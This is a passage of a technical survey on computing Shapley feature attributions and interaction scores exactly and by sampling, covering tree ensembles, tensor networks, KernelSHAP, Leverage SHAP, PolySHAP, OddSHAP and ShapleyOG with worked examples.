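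In the first row, marginal removal stays easy because it averages fixed-baseline games, one for each background row. Conditional removal has to find the rows that match each coalition, and these change with the coalition. Marzouk and colleagues also prove that marginal scores for these models can still be computed in polynomial time when the data follow a hidden Markov model, which generates the features in sequence from an unobserved state. This allows much richer dependence than assuming the features are independent.

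The first two rows differ only in how the ensemble combines its trees. If the output is a sum over trees, additivity lets us explain each tree separately and add the scores. A majority vote applies a threshold to the sum, so we can no longer do this. Users of a voting forest can avoid the problem by explaining the share of votes instead of the winning class.

Exact scores are also tractable for some logical models and hard for others. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for a large family of Boolean circuits when the features are independent. The circuits must be deterministic (the inputs to an OR gate are never true together) and decomposable (the inputs to an AND gate share no features). Without these conditions, even ranking features can be hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether one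 feature scores lower than another in a formula that is true when every feature in at least one of several lists is true.

#P-hardness rests on reductions between problems, so it survives OpenAI's refutation in October 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time), although lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

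These results all describe how worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem. A logistic regression with 12 features has only 4,096 coalitions, so we can still evaluate them all.

### A tree is a sum of small games

Trees matter most in practice, because boosted ensembles such as XGBoost are among the most widely used models for tabular data. Take a single tree, marginal removal and one background row, so that a missing feature takes its value from that row. Now pick a leaf and follow the path to it from the top. At each split on the path, we ask whether the explained input and the background row would each stay on the path:

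| Explained input stays | Background row stays | Consequence for reaching the leaf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The split imposes no condition |
| Yes | No | The feature must be present |
| No | Yes | The feature must be absent |
| No | No | No coalition reaches the leaf |

Let R be the set of features that must be present to reach a leaf, and L the set that must be absent. If repeated splits put a feature in both sets, no coalition reaches the leaf. Otherwise the leaf defines a small game in which a coalition is worth the leaf's value c if it contains all of R and none of L, and 0 if not.

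Suppose R contains features 1 and 2, L contains feature 3, and c = 1. Only the coalition {1,2} reaches the leaf. In the order 1, 2, 3, feature 2 adds 1 and feature 3 subtracts 1. The order 2, 1, 3 is the same except that feature 1 adds the 1. In the other four orders, feature 3 comes before feature 1 or feature 2, so every contribution is 0. Averaging over the six orders gives features 1 and 2 a score of 1/6 each and feature 3 a score of −1/3.

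For r features in R and ℓ in L, the general formulas are

$$\phi_i=c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,\ell!}{(r+\ell)!}\ \ (i\in R),\qquad \phi_i=-c\,\frac{r!\,(\ell-1)!}{(r+\ell)!}\ \ (i\in L)$$

and all other features score 0. A feature in R earns c in the orders where the rest of R comes before it and all of L comes after it. The total number of features doesn't appear in the formulas, because features that impose no condition at this leaf are null players.

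The running example is itself a tree. It splits on feature 1, then on 2 if 1 is present, then on 3 if both are present. Its four leaves have the values 0, 2, 8 and 11:

| Leaf value | R | L | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1, 2 | 3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | −8/3 |
| 11 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 11/3 | 11/3 | 11/3 |
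| Total | | | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Because Shapley scores are additive, we can add these scores over the leaves, average them over the background rows and add them over the trees. In this example, we evaluate four leaves instead of eight coalitions. A tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, even if the dataset has a thousand features.

The SII of a set S comes from the same leaves. If S lies within R and L together, let a be the number of features in R outside S, b the number in L outside S, and u the number of members of S in L. The leaf then contributes

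$$c\,(-1)^u\,\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}$$

For the pair {1,2}, the leaves worth 2, 8 and 11 contribute −2, 4 and 5.5, which add up to the 7.5 found earlier. A leaf contributes nothing if some member of S is in neither R nor L.

Tree ensembles also limit the number of scores to report. An interaction score can be non-zero only if all its features appear on one path from the root of a tree to a leaf. A hundred trees of depth six have at most 6,400 leaves, and each path contains at most six different sets of five features. So at most 38,400 of the about 75 million sets of five among 100 features can have a non-zero score.

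### Exact for which game?

The original TreeSHAP algorithm, which Lundberg and others published in 2020, offers marginal removal and a faster, path-dependent scheme that needs no background rows. In the path-dependent scheme, an input goes down both branches of a split on a missing feature, weighted by the share of training rows that took each branch. If a leaf has the value 8 and the two splits above it sent 50% and 25% of their rows towards it, the leaf contributes 8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1 to the empty coalition. Adding a feature to the coalition replaces its weight with 1 if the explained input stays on the path to the leaf, and with 0 if it doesn't.

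These weights don't always give conditional scores, although Lundberg and colleagues intended them to. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample, and their hardness result for empirical distributions implies that no polynomial-time method can fix the problem unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. Path-dependent scores are exact for a game that is neither the marginal nor the conditional one.

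That game depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions. Suppose two yes-or-no features are both "yes" in 40% of rows, both "no" in 40%, and each is the only "yes" in 10%. A tree outputs 1 when both are "yes" and 0 otherwise, and we explain a case where both are "yes". If the tree splits on feature 1 first, the path-dependent values are 0.4 for the empty coalition, 0.8 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and 1 for both. The scores are then 0.45 for feature 1 and 0.15 for feature 2. A tree that splits on feature 2 first makes the same predictions but swaps the two scores. Marginal and conditional removal both give each feature 0.3 in either tree.

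Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge this inconsistency in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* but report that the path-dependent scheme is still the most widely used because it is fast. The scheme seems a poor default when features are correlated and the explanation is supposed to describe the model's predictions. Marginal scores take longer to compute, in proportion to the number of background rows, but they don't change when someone rewrites the tree without changing its predictions.

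### Four ways to extract scores from trees

The main algorithms differ in which game they solve and how they handle interactions. In this table, D is the depth of the tree, d is the largest number of different features on one path, and s is the size of the sets:

| Method | Removal scheme | Scores | Work per prediction and tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TreeSHAP | Path-dependent or marginal | Mainly single features | Leaves × D² (path-dependent) |
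| TreeSHAP-IQ | Mainly path-dependent | SII of any order, and other indices with known weights | Leaves × D × (n − 1 choose s − 1), for all sets of size s |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | SII of any order | Nodes × dˢ⁻¹, for all sets of size s |
| Thies and colleagues | Marginal | Any index that is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients | Nodes, for each set and background row |

TreeSHAP-IQ, the method in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, passes through the tree once and stores the contributions of many coalitions together as the coefficients of a polynomial. It was about 10,000 times faster than direct computation on a credit dataset with 20 features, and about 1,000 times faster on two datasets with 14 and 16 features. It was no faster on the California housing data, which has eight features, because evaluating 256 coalitions directly takes little time. Its weakness is the factor that depends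 on n, which is 4,851 for triples among 100 features. It also needs storage for every possible triple.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP replaces this factor with one that depends on path length. For triples in trees with at most six different features on a path, the new factor is 36. The method uses the presence probability from the hardness proof. In the running example, if each of the other features is present with probability x, feature 1 adds 2 + 6x + 3x² on average. Its Shapley value is the average of this polynomial over all x from 0 to 1, which is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

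Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration, computes such averages exactly from a few well-chosen points. Two are enough here, since the polynomial is about 3.402 at x = 0.211 and 8.598 at x = 0.789, and their mean is 6. In general the rule needs half of d − s + 1 points, rounded up, so larger interactions need no more points than single features. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points gave results as accurate as single-precision arithmetic allows, even for very deep trees.

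On 12 XGBoost models, the method ran 1.06 to 10.6 times faster than TreeSHAP for single features and 3.8 to 58 times faster for pairs, using an ordinary processor. Explaining 1,000 predictions of a model with 1,000 large trees took 7.7 seconds instead of 29. On a graphics processor, the existing GPU version of TreeSHAP was still faster for pairs on three of the models. The method was 12 times faster than TreeSHAP-IQ for pairs and 1,209 times faster for sets of six, though that test used Python versions of both methods and a single prediction.

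Rounding errors may matter more than speed. On an image dataset, TreeSHAP's scores stopped adding up to the prediction once the trees were more than 32 levels deep, because the algorithm subtracts very large, nearly equal numbers, while the quadrature method remained stable. The CPU version of the quadrature method is now in XGBoost's code for the release after 3.2.0, so many users will get it without changing their programs.

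Thies and colleagues extend the leaf formulas above to other indices for the marginal game. They write a leaf's game in terms of its Möbius coefficients. A set made up of all of R and any subset of L has coefficient c if that subset has an even number of features and −c if it has an odd number. Every other set has coefficient 0. Any index that is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients therefore has a formula that depends only on the sizes of R, L and their overlaps with S. This covers SII, the Banzhaf index, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, and k-SII follows from SII by the usual correction.

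An earlier approach converted the tree into Fourier coefficients, another way of writing v as a sum of terms for sets of features. A tree of depth d can have up to about 4ᵈ of these. In tests on nine datasets, reading the scores directly from the leaves was between twice and more than 10,000 times faster, except for triples in trees of depth three, where the Fourier route was sometimes slightly quicker. (Thies and colleagues developed the method mainly for trees that they fit as proxies to other kinds of model.)

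### Tensor networks

Exact Shapley scores are tractable for trees because each leaf involves few features. They can also be tractable when every feature interacts with every other, provided a tensor network can represent the interactions compactly. The Möbius coefficients of a game with n features fill a table of 2ⁿ entries, or a tensor with one index per feature. A tensor network represents this tensor as many small linked tables, which form a chain in the simplest case, called a tensor train. The computation is tractable when the links stay narrow, meaning that combining one half of the features with the other requires only limited information about the first half.

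Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, also use the presence probability. They run the network with all the other features partly present to the same degree, repeat this for n different degrees, and calculate the totals for each coalition size from the results. Scoring one feature takes 2n runs, and scoring one pair takes 4(n − 1). With 100 features, that is 200 runs for a feature and 396 for a pair, so scoring all 4,950 pairs would take almost two million runs.

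Few people train tensor networks as their main model, so Heidari and colleagues usually fit one to imitate another model. The scores are then exact for the imitation. If the imitation's value differs from the original's by at most ε on every coalition, its Shapley values are off by at most 2ε and its pair scores by at most 4ε. That guarantee is hard to use because confirming ε for a black box would again require evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions.

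*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that the marginal scores of a tensor train can also be computed quickly in parallel: with polynomially many processors, the time grows only like a power of log n. Trees, linear models and tree ensembles that add their outputs can be rewritten as tensor trains, so the result applies to them too.

### Narrow networks and local graphs

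A binarized neural network restricts its weights and the outputs of its units to −1 and +1. Using the same rewriting, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove that the scores for such a network take polynomial time to compute if its width, the number of units in a layer, stays below a fixed limit. Computing them remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed. The degree of the polynomial may grow with the width, so a width of 50 could still make exact computation impractical. Limiting the threshold at which each unit switches on, as well as the width, prevents this growth in the degree.

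In a graph neural network that classifies molecules, the players are atoms, and removing an atom masks its features but leaves the bonds in place. Each layer passes information one bond further, so after two layers an atom's output depends only on atoms within two bonds of it. If the model's prediction is the sum of the atoms' outputs, the game is a sum of small local games, and additivity lets us solve each one separately. If no atom has more than nine others within two bonds, a molecule of 35 atoms needs at most 35 × 1,024 = 35,840 local evaluations instead of 34 billion. A densely connected graph, many layers or a non-linear step after the sum would remove most or all of this reduction.

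Thies and colleagues used one such method, GraphSHAP-IQ, to compute exact interaction scores for two-layer networks on molecules with up to 35 atoms. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists other models that have their own exact methods, including Gaussian processes and certain kernel methods, which predict from similarities between inputs.

### Enumerate, use structure or estimate

The choice of game should come before the choice of algorithm. Switching to path-dependent removal or log-odds just because an exact method exists for them changes the question being answered, and the exact result can mislead more than a rough estimate for the original game. In the copied-feature example, switching from conditional to marginal removal moved half of the total credit from one feature to the other, a far larger change than most estimation errors.

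Once the game is fixed, enumeration takes 2ⁿ times as long as one evaluation of v, where each evaluation includes all the background rows. A 12-hour run on one machine can cover 25 features at one millisecond per evaluation, 22 at ten milliseconds and 15 at one second. Enumeration works for any model and gives every kind of score at once, so it is the best choice whenever there is time for it. Treating groups of features as single players can make n small enough for enumeration, if the groups make sense to the reader.

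If enumeration takes too long, users should next check whether the model's structure matches the game. For a tree ensemble, the output must be a sum over the trees, and features must be removed either marginally or by the path-dependent scheme, if it was chosen deliberately. A linear output with marginal removal needs only the simple formula. A tensor network must have narrow links, and a graph network must have small neighbourhoods and a sum as its final step. Users should still check that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline. This catches rounding errors in deep trees but not a wrong removal scheme, since the scores add up under every scheme.

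All other cases require estimation, including most neural networks with more than about 25 features, voting ensembles, and conditional removal with dependent features. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the scores for moderately larger neural networks, but the worst-case time is still exponential.

If v is an average over, say, 50 sampled background rows, an exact method gives scores that are exact only for those rows, and another 50 rows would give somewhat different scores. If repeating the computation with new rows changes a feature's score by 0.3, there is little reason to compute an exact sum over coalitions when an estimate with an error of 0.05 takes a fraction of the time. The time saved would be better used to average over more background rows.

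## Estimating single-feature scores from a sample of subsets

When a game is too large to enumerate and the model's structure gives no shortcut, we have to evaluate v on a sample of the coalitions and estimate the scores from the results. Estimators differ in which coalitions they evaluate and how they combine the values. With the same number of evaluations, the squared errors of two estimators can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

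### Sampling orders

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, so the simplest estimator averages its contributions over a random sample of orders. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) traces this method, called permutation sampling, to a 2009 paper by Castro, Gómez and Tejada. Once we know v(∅) and v(N), each order of the n features takes n − 1 new evaluations of v and gives one contribution for every feature. The contributions in each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates do too.

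In the running example, feature 1 adds 2 in three of the six orders, 8 in one and 11 in two, so its mean contribution is 6 and the variance is 17. The average over m random orders has a variance of 17/m, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 17/0.01 = 1,700 orders. A game with eight coalitions doesn't need sampling, but the same arithmetic applies to large games, and halving the standard error always takes four times as many orders.

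A cheap improvement is to follow each order with its reverse:

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Reverse order | Feature 1 adds | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 5 |

The pair averages have a variance of 0.5, compared with 8.5 for the average of two independent orders. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 50 pairs, or 100 orders, instead of 1,700 independent orders.

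Pairing works so well here because feature 1 comes before feature 2 in one order of each pair and after it in the other. The 6 that these features produce together goes to whichever arrives second, so feature 1 gets it in one of the two orders and its average share is 3, the correct value. The same argument applies to every two-feature coefficient in any game, and single-feature coefficients contribute the same amount in every order. The remaining error comes from the 3 that all three features produce together.

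Pairing an order with its reverse can also increase the variance. In the three-feature majority game, which outputs 1 when at least two features are present, a feature adds 1 if it arrives second and 0 otherwise. Reversing an order leaves the same feature second, so the reverse order gives no new information. The average over a pair therefore has twice the variance of the average over two independent orders.

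### How many orders are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that we can calculate before sampling. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) uses it to show that an estimate is within ε of the true score with probability 1 − δ if the number of samples satisfies

$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where r is the range of the feature's contributions. Feature 1's contributions run from 2 to 11, so r = 9. To be within 0.2 with 95% probability, the bound asks for 3,735 orders. The variance of 17 suggests that about 1,630 would do.

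The bound is pessimistic because it uses only the range, so it must cover the worst case, in which half the contributions are at each extreme. In this example the worst-case variance is 20.25, not far from the actual 17. The gap is wider when large contributions are rare. If a feature added 9 in 5% of the orders and 0 in the rest, the variance of its contributions would be 3.85 and about 370 orders would be enough, but the bound would still require 3,735. For a black-box model, r is often unknown. If the output is a probability, contributions must lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2 is safe but usually far too large.

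### Sampling each coalition size separately

Feature 1 adds 2 to the empty coalition, 5 on average to a coalition of one feature, and 11 to the coalition of both others. These differences between coalition sizes account for 14 of the 17 in the variance of its contributions. Stratified sampling removes that part by drawing a fixed number of contributions at each size, then averaging the means for each size with equal weight. With m contributions divided equally among the three sizes, the variance of the estimate is 3/m instead of 17/m.

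Dividing the measurements unequally lowers the variance. Feature 1 can join only one coalition of size zero and one of size two, so each of those sizes needs only one measurement. If we use the rest on size one, where the contributions are 8 and 2, the variance falls to about 1/m.

We don't know in advance which subset sizes have the highest variance. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a two-stage method that uses some of the samples to estimate the variance at each size, then allocates the rest based on those estimates. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation* proves that, with the best allocation, stratified sampling never has a higher variance than permutation sampling. With more than (n + 1)²/4 samples, or about 110 for 20 features, stratifying also gives a lower error bound (*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, 2013) than applying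 Hoeffding's inequality to the whole sample.

The drawback is the number of strata. With 100 features, each feature has 100 coalition sizes to sample, which makes 10,000 strata. If we sample the strata independently, each contribution takes two evaluations and improves the estimate for only one feature.

### Using every evaluation for every feature

As the last section showed, every v(S) counts towards every feature's score, positively for the features in S and negatively for the others. Maximum sample reuse, which Wang and Jia introduced for Banzhaf values, estimates the scores directly from these terms. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, give the general form:

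$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{S\ \text{sampled}}\frac{v(S)}{q(S)}\times\begin{cases}p_{|S|-1} & i\in S\\ -p_{|S|} & i\notin S\end{cases}$$

Here q(S) is the probability of drawing S, and p_s is the Shapley weight of a coalition of s other features. One evaluation now updates all n scores.

The drawback of sample reuse is that its variance depends on the size of v itself instead of the differences between neighbouring coalitions. If we sample the running example by choosing a size from 0 to 3 at random and then a coalition of that size, the variance for feature 1 is about 46 per evaluation. Adding 100 to every output doesn't change any contribution or affect permutation sampling, but it raises the variance of sample reuse to about 51,000, so a standard error of 0.1 would take five million evaluations. Subtracting v(∅) from every output fixes this artificial case, but it doesn't help when the empty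 input is unusual and most coalitions have values far from v(∅).

Thies and colleagues prove that, under this sampling scheme, the variance of a single feature's estimated score is at most proportional to (max |v|)² log n divided by the budget. The bound therefore grows slowly with n, and the main problem is the scale of v.

Stratified SVARM, from *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023), keeps separate averages of v for each feature and coalition size, with and without the feature, and updates them from evaluations shared across features. Because coalitions of the same size tend to have similar values, this stratification reduces the variance. If the variance within each stratum stays below a constant, the bound on the mean squared error grows only with log n rather than with n, as earlier bounds did.

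### KernelSHAP: scores from a regression

Regression can also use each evaluation for every feature, with much less variance. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP algorithm uses the property behind Faith-Shap, that the Shapley values are the best additive approximation of v, which Charnes and others proved in 1988. With a fixed amount $x_i$ for each feature i, the sum to minimise is

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\Big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Big]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

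subject to the constraint that the $x_i$ add up to v(N) − v(∅).

With three features, all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/6. If we ignore the constraint for the moment, setting the derivatives to zero gives three equations:

$$3x_1+x_2+x_3=12,\qquad x_1+3x_2+x_3=8,\qquad x_1+x_2+3x_3=2$$

The number on the right of each equation is the total value of the coalitions that contain the feature, excluding the full set. For feature 1 it is 2 + 8 + 2 = 12. The solution is 3.8, 1.8 and −1.2, which add up to 4.4. The constraint requires a sum of 11, so 6.6 is missing. Because the weights are symmetric across features, adding 2.2 to each number makes up the difference with the smallest increase in error. That gives 6, 4 and 1, the Shapley values.

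The additive function with these numbers fits the game badly. It predicts 6 for {1}, where v is 2, and 5 for {2,3}, where v is 0. The regression still returns the correct scores if the sum includes all the coalitions. But KernelSHAP includes only the coalitions it has sampled, so its answer depends on the errors for those coalitions. If we evaluate only {1}, {2,3}, {2} and {1,3}, the constrained regression returns 6.5, 4.5 and 0.

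Even so, regression works better than its poor fit suggests. If v is exactly additive, KernelSHAP recovers the scores exactly from about as many coalitions as there are features, provided the sampled coalitions determine each feature's coefficient uniquely. Permutation sampling would also be exact for an additive v, but estimates from sample reuse would still have a large variance.

### Leverage SHAP: different coalitions and a guarantee

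KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to the weights w, which favours very small and very large ones. With 20 features, 30% of the draws go to the 40 coalitions of size 1 or 19, and 3% go to the 184,756 coalitions of size 10. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that this choice is a heuristic. The regression theorem sets the weights in the sum but doesn't determine how to sample the terms.

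They replace it with leverage scores, a standard tool from statistics. A row's leverage score measures how much the solution of a regression can depend on that row, and sampling rows in proportion to their leverage gives near-optimal guarantees. Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole table, which here has 2ⁿ − 2 rows. Musco and Witter prove that, once the constraint is built in, the leverage of coalition S is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size. To sample by leverage, one can therefore choose a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. Each of the 19 sizes in the example above gets 5.3% of the draws. The regression then adjusts the weight of each sampled coalition for its probability of selection, so it still estimates the same quantity.

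The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, was the first regression estimator of this kind with a guarantee for a finite budget. Write L(x) for the sum that the full regression minimises. With a budget of order

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

the estimate $\tilde\phi$ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L(\tilde\phi)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,L(\phi)$$

For a fixed accuracy and failure probability, the number of evaluations needed grows like n log n. The constant is unspecified, so we can't work out from this rate alone how many evaluations a particular prediction needs.

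The guarantee also concerns the regression's fit, and its consequence for the scores depends on how close v is to additive. Musco and Witter show that if the estimated scores differ from the true ones by amounts whose squares add up to D, then L rises by exactly D/n. The squared errors therefore add up to at most nε L(φ). In the running example L(φ) is 14.5, so ε = 0.01 limits the total squared error to 3 × 0.01 × 14.5 ≈ 0.44. In an additive game L(φ) is 0 and the estimate must be exact. In a game dominated by interactions L(φ) is large and the guarantee is weak. This isn't just a weakness of the proof, since Musco and Witter found that all the regression estimators they tested became less accurate as v moved further from additive. (Tyler Chen and others have since proved a finite-budget guarantee for KernelSHAP as well.)

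Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets with tree models, for which they could compute exact scores. On average, it had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. On crime data from US communities, with ten evaluations per feature, Leverage SHAP's average squared error relative to the size of the scores was 0.014, compared with 0.023 for the library version and 0.118 for a basic KernelSHAP without the library's refinements.

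Those refinements matter more than the new sampling weights. Like Leverage SHAP, the library version evaluates every sampled coalition S together with its complement, the features not in S. In separate tests, this pairing reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more at every budget. Avoiding repeated coalitions helped when there were few features but made little difference when there were many. Pairing is the first refinement to add when writing your own KernelSHAP.

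### Correcting a proxy model

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP are most accurate when an additive function fits v well. Another approach is to fit v more closely with a function whose own Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a tree ensemble (see the previous section). The ensemble learns to predict v from the sampled coalitions, with one yes-or-no input per feature to indicate whether it is present.

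However, the exact scores of this proxy model f are not the scores of v, and they may stay wrong however large the budget. Witter and colleagues use additivity to correct them:

$$\hat\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\hat\phi_i(v-f)$$

The first term is exact, and sample reuse estimates the second. The variance of that estimate now depends on the size of v − f, which is small if the proxy f approximates v well.

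Suppose the proxy f for the running example has learned that feature 1 adds 2 and that features 1 and 2 together add 6 more, but has missed the 3 that needs all three features. Its exact scores are 5, 3 and 0. The difference v − f is 3 for the full set and 0 for every other coalition, so the correction averages 1 for each feature. For feature 1, the correction has a variance of 3 per evaluation, compared with 46 without a proxy. A poor proxy can increase the variance. If f is the additive function with weights 6, 4 and 1, its scores are already right and the correction averages 0, but the correction adds noise with a variance of 70.

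If the method fits the proxy and estimates the correction from the same coalitions, the correction will be too small, because the proxy was already fitted to those values. Witter and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting. They divide the sample into ten parts, train a proxy on nine, estimate the correction on the tenth, and repeat for each part. Averaging the ten results gives unbiased scores. With tree proxies, skipping cross-fitting made the method 2.6 to 9.9 times faster but typically raised the error by a factor of 1.8.

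On eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature, the tree version's average error was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. Some of this advantage comes from the choice of models to explain. Witter and colleagues used neural networks for the smaller datasets, but for those with 30 or more features they used random forests because they needed exact scores for comparison. A tree proxy can easily approximate a random forest. With very few evaluations per feature, the tree version was less accurate than KernelSHAP because it had too few coalitions to train on.

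The method has already found users. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), which measures how strongly each variable confounds a causal estimate, uses it for its main experiments.

### PolySHAP: adding products of features

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) keeps the regression's single-feature terms and adds terms for pairs, triples or any other chosen sets of features. Each added term is included in a prediction only when all the features in its set are present. The fitted coefficients are then converted into Shapley values by dividing each one equally among the features in its set.

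With order 2 and every coalition included, the coefficients are the order-2 Faith-Shap scores, and this conversion turns them into the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the conversion gives the exact Shapley values for any choice of extra terms, as long as the regression includes every coalition. With a smaller budget, the extra terms improve the estimates because the regression explains more of v.

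Pelegrina and colleagues fit a similar model in terms of Shapley interaction indices. They prove that it recovers the exact scores for orders 1 to 3 and conjecture the same for higher orders.

The regression needs more evaluations than it has terms, and with 101 features there are 171,801 terms up to order 3. In experiments on 15 games, PolySHAP with triples was the most accurate method on several games with up to 30 features. With 60 or more features, it could include only a small fraction of the triples, and the improvement was modest.

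Fitting pairs of features gives no benefit if the sample already includes each subset's complement. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP then returns exactly the same scores as order-2 PolySHAP on the same sample, provided the sample is large enough to fit the pairs. This explains why including complements helps KernelSHAP so much, and it means that a more complicated regression is only worthwhile from order 3 upwards.

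### OddSHAP: dropping the half that cancels

A later paper by an overlapping team, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explains this result by splitting v into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so it contributes nothing to any Shapley value. In the running example, feature 1 changes the even part by −4.5 when it joins the empty coalition and by +4.5 when it joins features 2 and 3. The change is +3 when it joins feature 2 alone and −3 when it joins feature 3 alone. Changes that cancel always have the same Shapley weight, so the total is zero. A regression that fits the even part is therefore fitting something that has no effect on the Shapley values.

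Evaluating a coalition and its complement gives the odd part for that pair exactly. For {1} and {2,3} it is (2 − 0)/2 = 1. To fit only this part, OddSHAP writes v as a sum of Fourier terms. The term for a set T equals +1 if the coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Terms for sets with an odd number of members belong to the odd part, and all others belong to the even part. If $\beta_T$ is the coefficient of T, the score is

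$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

In the running example, the coefficients of the three single features are −23/8, −15/8 and −3/8, and that of the triple is −3/8. The single-feature terms alone give the Banzhaf values, 5.75, 3.75 and 0.75. Adding the triple's contribution of 0.25 to each gives 6, 4 and 1, using only four of the eight coefficients.

With 100 features there are still 161,700 triples, so OddSHAP has to choose among them. It first fits a tree ensemble to the sampled values and extracts the odd terms with the largest coefficients. Then it runs the regression with these terms and one term for each feature, limiting the total number of terms to a tenth of the evaluation budget. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it skips the regression and returns the tree ensemble's scores.

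Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on eight games with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table shows four of them, with mean squared errors divided by Leverage SHAP's:

| Estimator | Film reviews (14 tokens) | Cancer (30 features) | Health survey (79 features) | Crime (101 features) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum sample reuse | 9.7 | 690 | 76 | 48 |
| SVARM | 4.8 | 109 | 65 | 20 |
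| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree proxy with correction | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The model being explained is a language model in the film-review game and a tree ensemble in the other three. Sample reuse does worst in all four games, as we would expect because it depends on the size of v. The corrected tree proxy does best on film reviews but is much worse than Leverage SHAP on the cancer data, so it is a less reliable default than its average results suggest.

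With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 terms, OddSHAP's error was at least 6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's in each of the seven games reported, and 62 times lower on the cancer data. The comparison leaves out an eighth game, on house prices, because the improvement there was an outlier. When Fumagalli and colleagues raised the number of terms further, towards half the number of evaluations, the regression began to overfit and the error rose again.

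Another method uses a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. At the budgets it allows, it beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models. It did worse than permutation sampling on the language model and an image classifier, probably because larger interactions matter in these networks. OddSHAP is safer when we don't know how complex the interactions are.

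OddSHAP's running time grows with the cube of the budget unless the user caps the number of terms. Pairing also gives the regression half as many rows as unpaired coalitions would, so it isn't guaranteed to help, although it did in all the games tested.

### Choosing coalitions as the values come in

All the methods so far choose coalitions by size, before seeing most of the results. They would treat 50 features alike even if the first hundred evaluations showed that only three matter. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each coalition using the values already observed. It models v with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every coalition, and then evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty in the Shapley values. This takes fewer evaluations but a lot of computation between them. One run with 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours, not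 counting the evaluations themselves.

In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) made this 233 to 1,634 times faster without losing accuracy on average. They model only the odd part of v, so the Gaussian process needs half as many observations, and they evaluate each chosen coalition together with its complement. They also refit the model only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. On the crime data, which has 101 features, choosing 2,048 coalitions took less than a minute instead of 18 hours.

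In tests on 15 games with 13 to 111 players, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP, the next best method, to reach the same accuracy. On a few games with at most 20 players it came second or third, and Rundel and colleagues don't know why.

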